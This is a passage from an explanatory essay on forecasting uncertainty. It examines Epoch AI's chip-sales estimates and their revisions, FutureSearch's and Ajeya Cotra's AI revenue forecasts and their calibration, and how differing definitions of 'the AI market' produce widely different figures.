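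The central values of the two shares imply that the two sites held about 57% of all Trainium2 chips. If the count of a million is right, Amazon's total means that the true share was about 74%, near the highest that the ranges allow. A total of 2.5 million would mean only 41%. Epoch AI had counted the chips at the two sites fairly carefully from above, but the estimated share also depended on the number of chips elsewhere, for which it had only indirect evidence. An older forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley was more accurate. In February 2025, the bank expected 1.1 million Trainium2 chips to be produced that year, the number Epoch AI now assigns to 2025.

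Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon, and the errors were in fact smallest for Nvidia and largest for Amazon.

### Why the price distribution hardly mattered

In January 2026, Epoch AI also changed some of its price distributions to log-normal. It had used uniform distributions for chips from AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, and normal distributions for the TPU, Google's own AI chip. Epoch AI reports that the change had only a minor effect on its medians and intervals, which is explained by the width of the price ranges.

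The price range for the TPU v5e, a small and cheap version, is $2,000 to $3,500, and is itself the result of a simulation. Google buys the chips from Broadcom, which spends $950 to $1,400 to make each one and earns a gross margin of perhaps 50 to 65%. The price is the cost divided by one minus the margin, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a margin of 60%. Calculating the price from both low ends, and then from both high ends, would give a wider range of $1,900 to $4,000, as with the low and high cases of the worked market.

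A 90% interval of $2,000 to $3,500 for the price of a chip gives a log standard deviation (σ) of ln(3,500 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 3.29, or 0.17. A normal distribution with this interval has a median of $2,750, and a log-normal has a median of $2,646. Switching from the normal to the log-normal raises the median number of chips that $1 billion buys by 4%, from 364,000 to 378,000. The ends of the interval for the number of chips stay at 286,000 and 500,000, because they are $1 billion divided by the 95th and 5th percentiles of the price, which are the same in both distributions. AMD's widest price range, $10,000 to $20,000, has a σ of 0.21, and the switch moves its median by 6%. The switch more than halves the median for spend per buyer in the worked market, where σ is 0.84.

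Epoch AI's other changes in early 2026 were to the structure of the calculation or its evidence, and two of them mattered much more.

| Revision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Log-normal prices for AMD and Google chips | minor |
| Corrected Nvidia prices, followed by higher price assumptions | almost none on the Hopper total |
| New product mix and profit margins for Google's chips | 5% more chips, 3% higher cost, 36% more computing capacity |
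| Amazon's disclosure instead of data-centre evidence | 44% fewer Trainium2 chips |

The change for Google's chips affected the estimate of computing capacity far more than the estimate of chip numbers because successive versions differ so much in power. After talking to experts, Epoch AI concluded that Google switches from one version to the next within a few months, sooner than was assumed in the model. A billion dollars buys about 370,000 v5e chips at their median price, which can do the work of 74,000 of Nvidia's H100, the main Hopper chip. The same amount buys 244,000 of the later v6e chips, which can do the work of 226,000 H100s. Assigning revenue to the later version can therefore triple the estimated capacity, whereas using the low end of the v5e's price range instead of the middle raises it by about a third, and using the high end lowers it by about a quarter.

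Errors of this kind also carry over into another Epoch AI simulation, which estimates how much memory and advanced silicon the chips use, because it takes the chip totals as inputs, according to its *FAQ*. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for a dataset on chip ownership records a bookkeeping error in which the program failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a residual category and so counted about a million H100-equivalents twice. This inflated the total by around 5%, slightly more than the 4% by which the choice of distribution changes the v5e count.

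### FutureSearch's forecast of OpenAI's revenue

Estimating past sales is easier than forecasting future ones. In May 2025 the forecasting company FutureSearch predicted OpenAI's annualised run rate (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) for the middle of 2027. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) gave a median of $39 billion and an 80% interval of $11 billion to $70 billion.

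FutureSearch based the interval on three scenarios and described no simulation on the page. In the low scenario, competitors overtake OpenAI, more of its researchers leave, and a shortage of data centres constrains it, so revenue peaks in 2026 and then falls slightly. FutureSearch gave this outcome or a worse one a 10% chance. In the middle scenario, OpenAI keeps its lead while growth slows. The high scenario adds up optimistic revenue from each product line and depends on AI agents replacing human workers in customer service, software engineering and research.

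OpenAI reached these levels much sooner. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (2026) cites press reports of a run rate above $40 billion in August 2026 and near $50 billion at the end of September, so the company passed the mid-2027 median about ten months early. Here are the original and November 2026 forecasts for the same date.

| Forecast made in | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Median ÷ 10th | 90th ÷ median |
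|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $11 billion | $39 billion | $70 billion | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| November 2026 | $64 billion | $95 billion | $145 billion | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The outcome is not yet known, but under the newer forecast, revenue has about a five-in-six chance of exceeding the top of the original interval.

The last two columns of the table suggest that the first interval went wrong by being nearly symmetric in dollars rather than in ratios. It extends $28 billion below the median and $31 billion above it, which allows revenue to be 3.5 times lower than the median but only 1.8 times higher. A log-normal with the same median and 10th percentile has a 90th percentile of $138 billion, so its interval would comfortably include the current median. FutureSearch called its range extraordinarily wide, but this was true only of the lower end. The newer interval is nearly symmetric in ratios,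 as a log-normal interval would be.

Adding up optimistic values for every product should, if anything, have made the high scenario too extreme, as it does in the worked market. The scenario was still too low, so the optimistic values themselves must have been too modest. FutureSearch put OpenAI's run rate at $8 billion in March 2025 and its growth at about 200% a year. If the run rate kept tripling every year, it would reach $95 billion after two and a quarter years, which matches the current median. FutureSearch had reason not to assume that growth would continue, because most companies that triple their revenue soon slow down. But its 90th percentile of $70 billion implied less than a 10% chance of growth continuing at the same rate, and that now looks too low.

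FutureSearch (2026) bases its newer median on an expected run rate of $63 billion to $68 billion at the end of 2026, followed by growth of 20 to 25% in each of the next two quarters. Compounding the low values gives $91 billion, and compounding the high values gives $106 billion. FutureSearch adds that a second forecast of the same quantity also came to about $95 billion, but this is weak support because FutureSearch says it kept its estimate steady to agree with that forecast.

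The current interval may be too narrow again. FutureSearch's median for mid-2027 was $42 billion in June 2026, $64.5 billion in August and $92 billion in October. The median more than doubled in five months, but the stated 90th percentile is only about 1.5 times the median for a date more than seven months away.

### What a single outcome can show

If revenue does end up above $70 billion, an 80% interval will have missed, as one in five such intervals does for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If a reader thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be perfectly calibrated or overconfident, with 80% intervals that contain the true value only half the time, a miss raises the probability of overconfidence from 50% to 71%, because it is 2.5 times as likely from the overconfident forecaster (50% against 20%). A hit would have lowered that probability to 38%, so neither result would be strong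 evidence about whether the forecaster is overconfident.

The size of a miss adds some information. FutureSearch did not say how its first distribution continued above the 90th percentile. The chance of revenue of $95 billion or more was about 1 in 40 if the upper half was shaped like a log-normal distribution, and about 1 in 100 if it was shaped like a normal one. Revenue that high would be stronger evidence against the forecast than revenue of $71 billion, but it would still be a single outcome.

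Twenty independent forecasts would be enough to distinguish the two forecasters fairly reliably. A calibrated forecaster would get at least 13 hits out of 20 about 97% of the time, and the overconfident one only 13%. FutureSearch's revenue forecasts are far from independent, because they concern one company and build on one another.

In a survey in December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting in Planned Obsolescence, predicted that the combined annualised revenue of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would rise from about $4.5 billion to about $17 billion by December 2025. It reached about $30.5 billion, 1.8 times the forecast. Cotra suspects that the starting figure, which the survey's organisers had supplied, was too low and should have been about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth Cotra expected to that figure gives a forecast of $24 billion, and the outcome was 1.26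 times that. On a logarithmic scale, the error in the starting figure, which nobody had treated as uncertain, would account for 60% of the forecast's error.

Cotra's next forecast, for December 2026, has a median of $110 billion and a 20th-to-80th percentile range of $60 billion to $300 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. OpenAI is now near $50 billion, so the total has probably already passed Cotra's median, though it is still well inside the range. Even in ratios, that range extends further above the median than below it, whereas FutureSearch's first interval extended further below.

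The low forecasts by FutureSearch and Cotra both concern OpenAI's revenue, and both were low because businesses and consumers bought far more AI than expected, so they are not two separate pieces of evidence about forecasters. Even twenty forecasts about AI companies made in the same month could all be wrong for the same reason, so a useful set of scored forecasts has to cover different industries and years.

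### Which market?

A forecast can be scored only if everyone agrees on what it measures. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compares four figures for 2025 that the trade press calls "the AI market". Three come from the investment firm Menlo Ventures and the research firms IDC and Gartner, and the fourth is Dubach's own total.

| Source | Size | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | what US businesses consider their spending on generative AI, from a survey of 495 technology managers |
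| Dubach | $100 billion to $135 billion | revenue and run rates of 68 suppliers worldwide, after removing some double counting |
| IDC | $307 billion | hardware, software and services sold as AI solutions, without consumer devices |
| Gartner | $1,478 billion | all AI spending, including the full price of any product with an AI feature |

The largest figure is 40 times the smallest. A $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds its full price to Gartner's total and nothing to IDC's. Such devices account for $389 billion of Gartner's total, which is more than IDC's entire figure.

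Dubach tries to reconcile each figure with the next by subtracting what the narrower one leaves out. The direction of each step is convincing, but the amounts are rough. The deductions listed between Gartner and IDC add up to $1,089 billion, about $80 billion less than the gap they are meant to explain. Dubach also concedes that some of the agreement with Menlo's $37 billion, at the bottom of the sequence, is coincidence. Timing is also a problem because the suppliers' total includes run rates from as late as May 2026. In a market that triples every year, measuring six months later raises a figure by a factor of 1.7.

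The figures of $37 billion and $1,478 billion measure different quantities, so draws from a distribution fitted to both would be meaningless. Treated as the ends of a 90% interval, they would give a log-normal with a σ of 1.12, slightly wider than the one for revenue in the worked market, but no future disclosure could show that a value halfway between them was correct. The earlier technique of choosing between two formulas at random in each draw works only when both formulas estimate the same quantity.

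Smaller differences in definition can matter as much as the stated uncertainty. OpenAI's recognised revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year, while the run rate in the August headlines was over $40 billion because it was the revenue from a single, later month multiplied by twelve. The two largest AI companies also differ in how they count sales made through cloud providers such as Microsoft. OpenAI counts only its own share of the price, while Anthropic counts the full price. You and Bye's combined $105 billion therefore includes revenue counted in two different ways.

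An estimate can differ from an official figure if they are based on different definitions of what to count. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei produced about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, but the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. Epoch AI thinks the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, without imported parts.

The market in the worked example has a similar gap between what customers pay and what software companies receive. Its formula multiplies the number of buyers by what each one spends, so it estimates what customers pay. If half of all sales go through resellers who keep 30% of the price, the software companies receive only 85% of that amount. The median then falls from $400 million to $340 million, and the chance that the companies together receive less than $200 million rises from 25% to 30%, even though the input distributions are unchanged.
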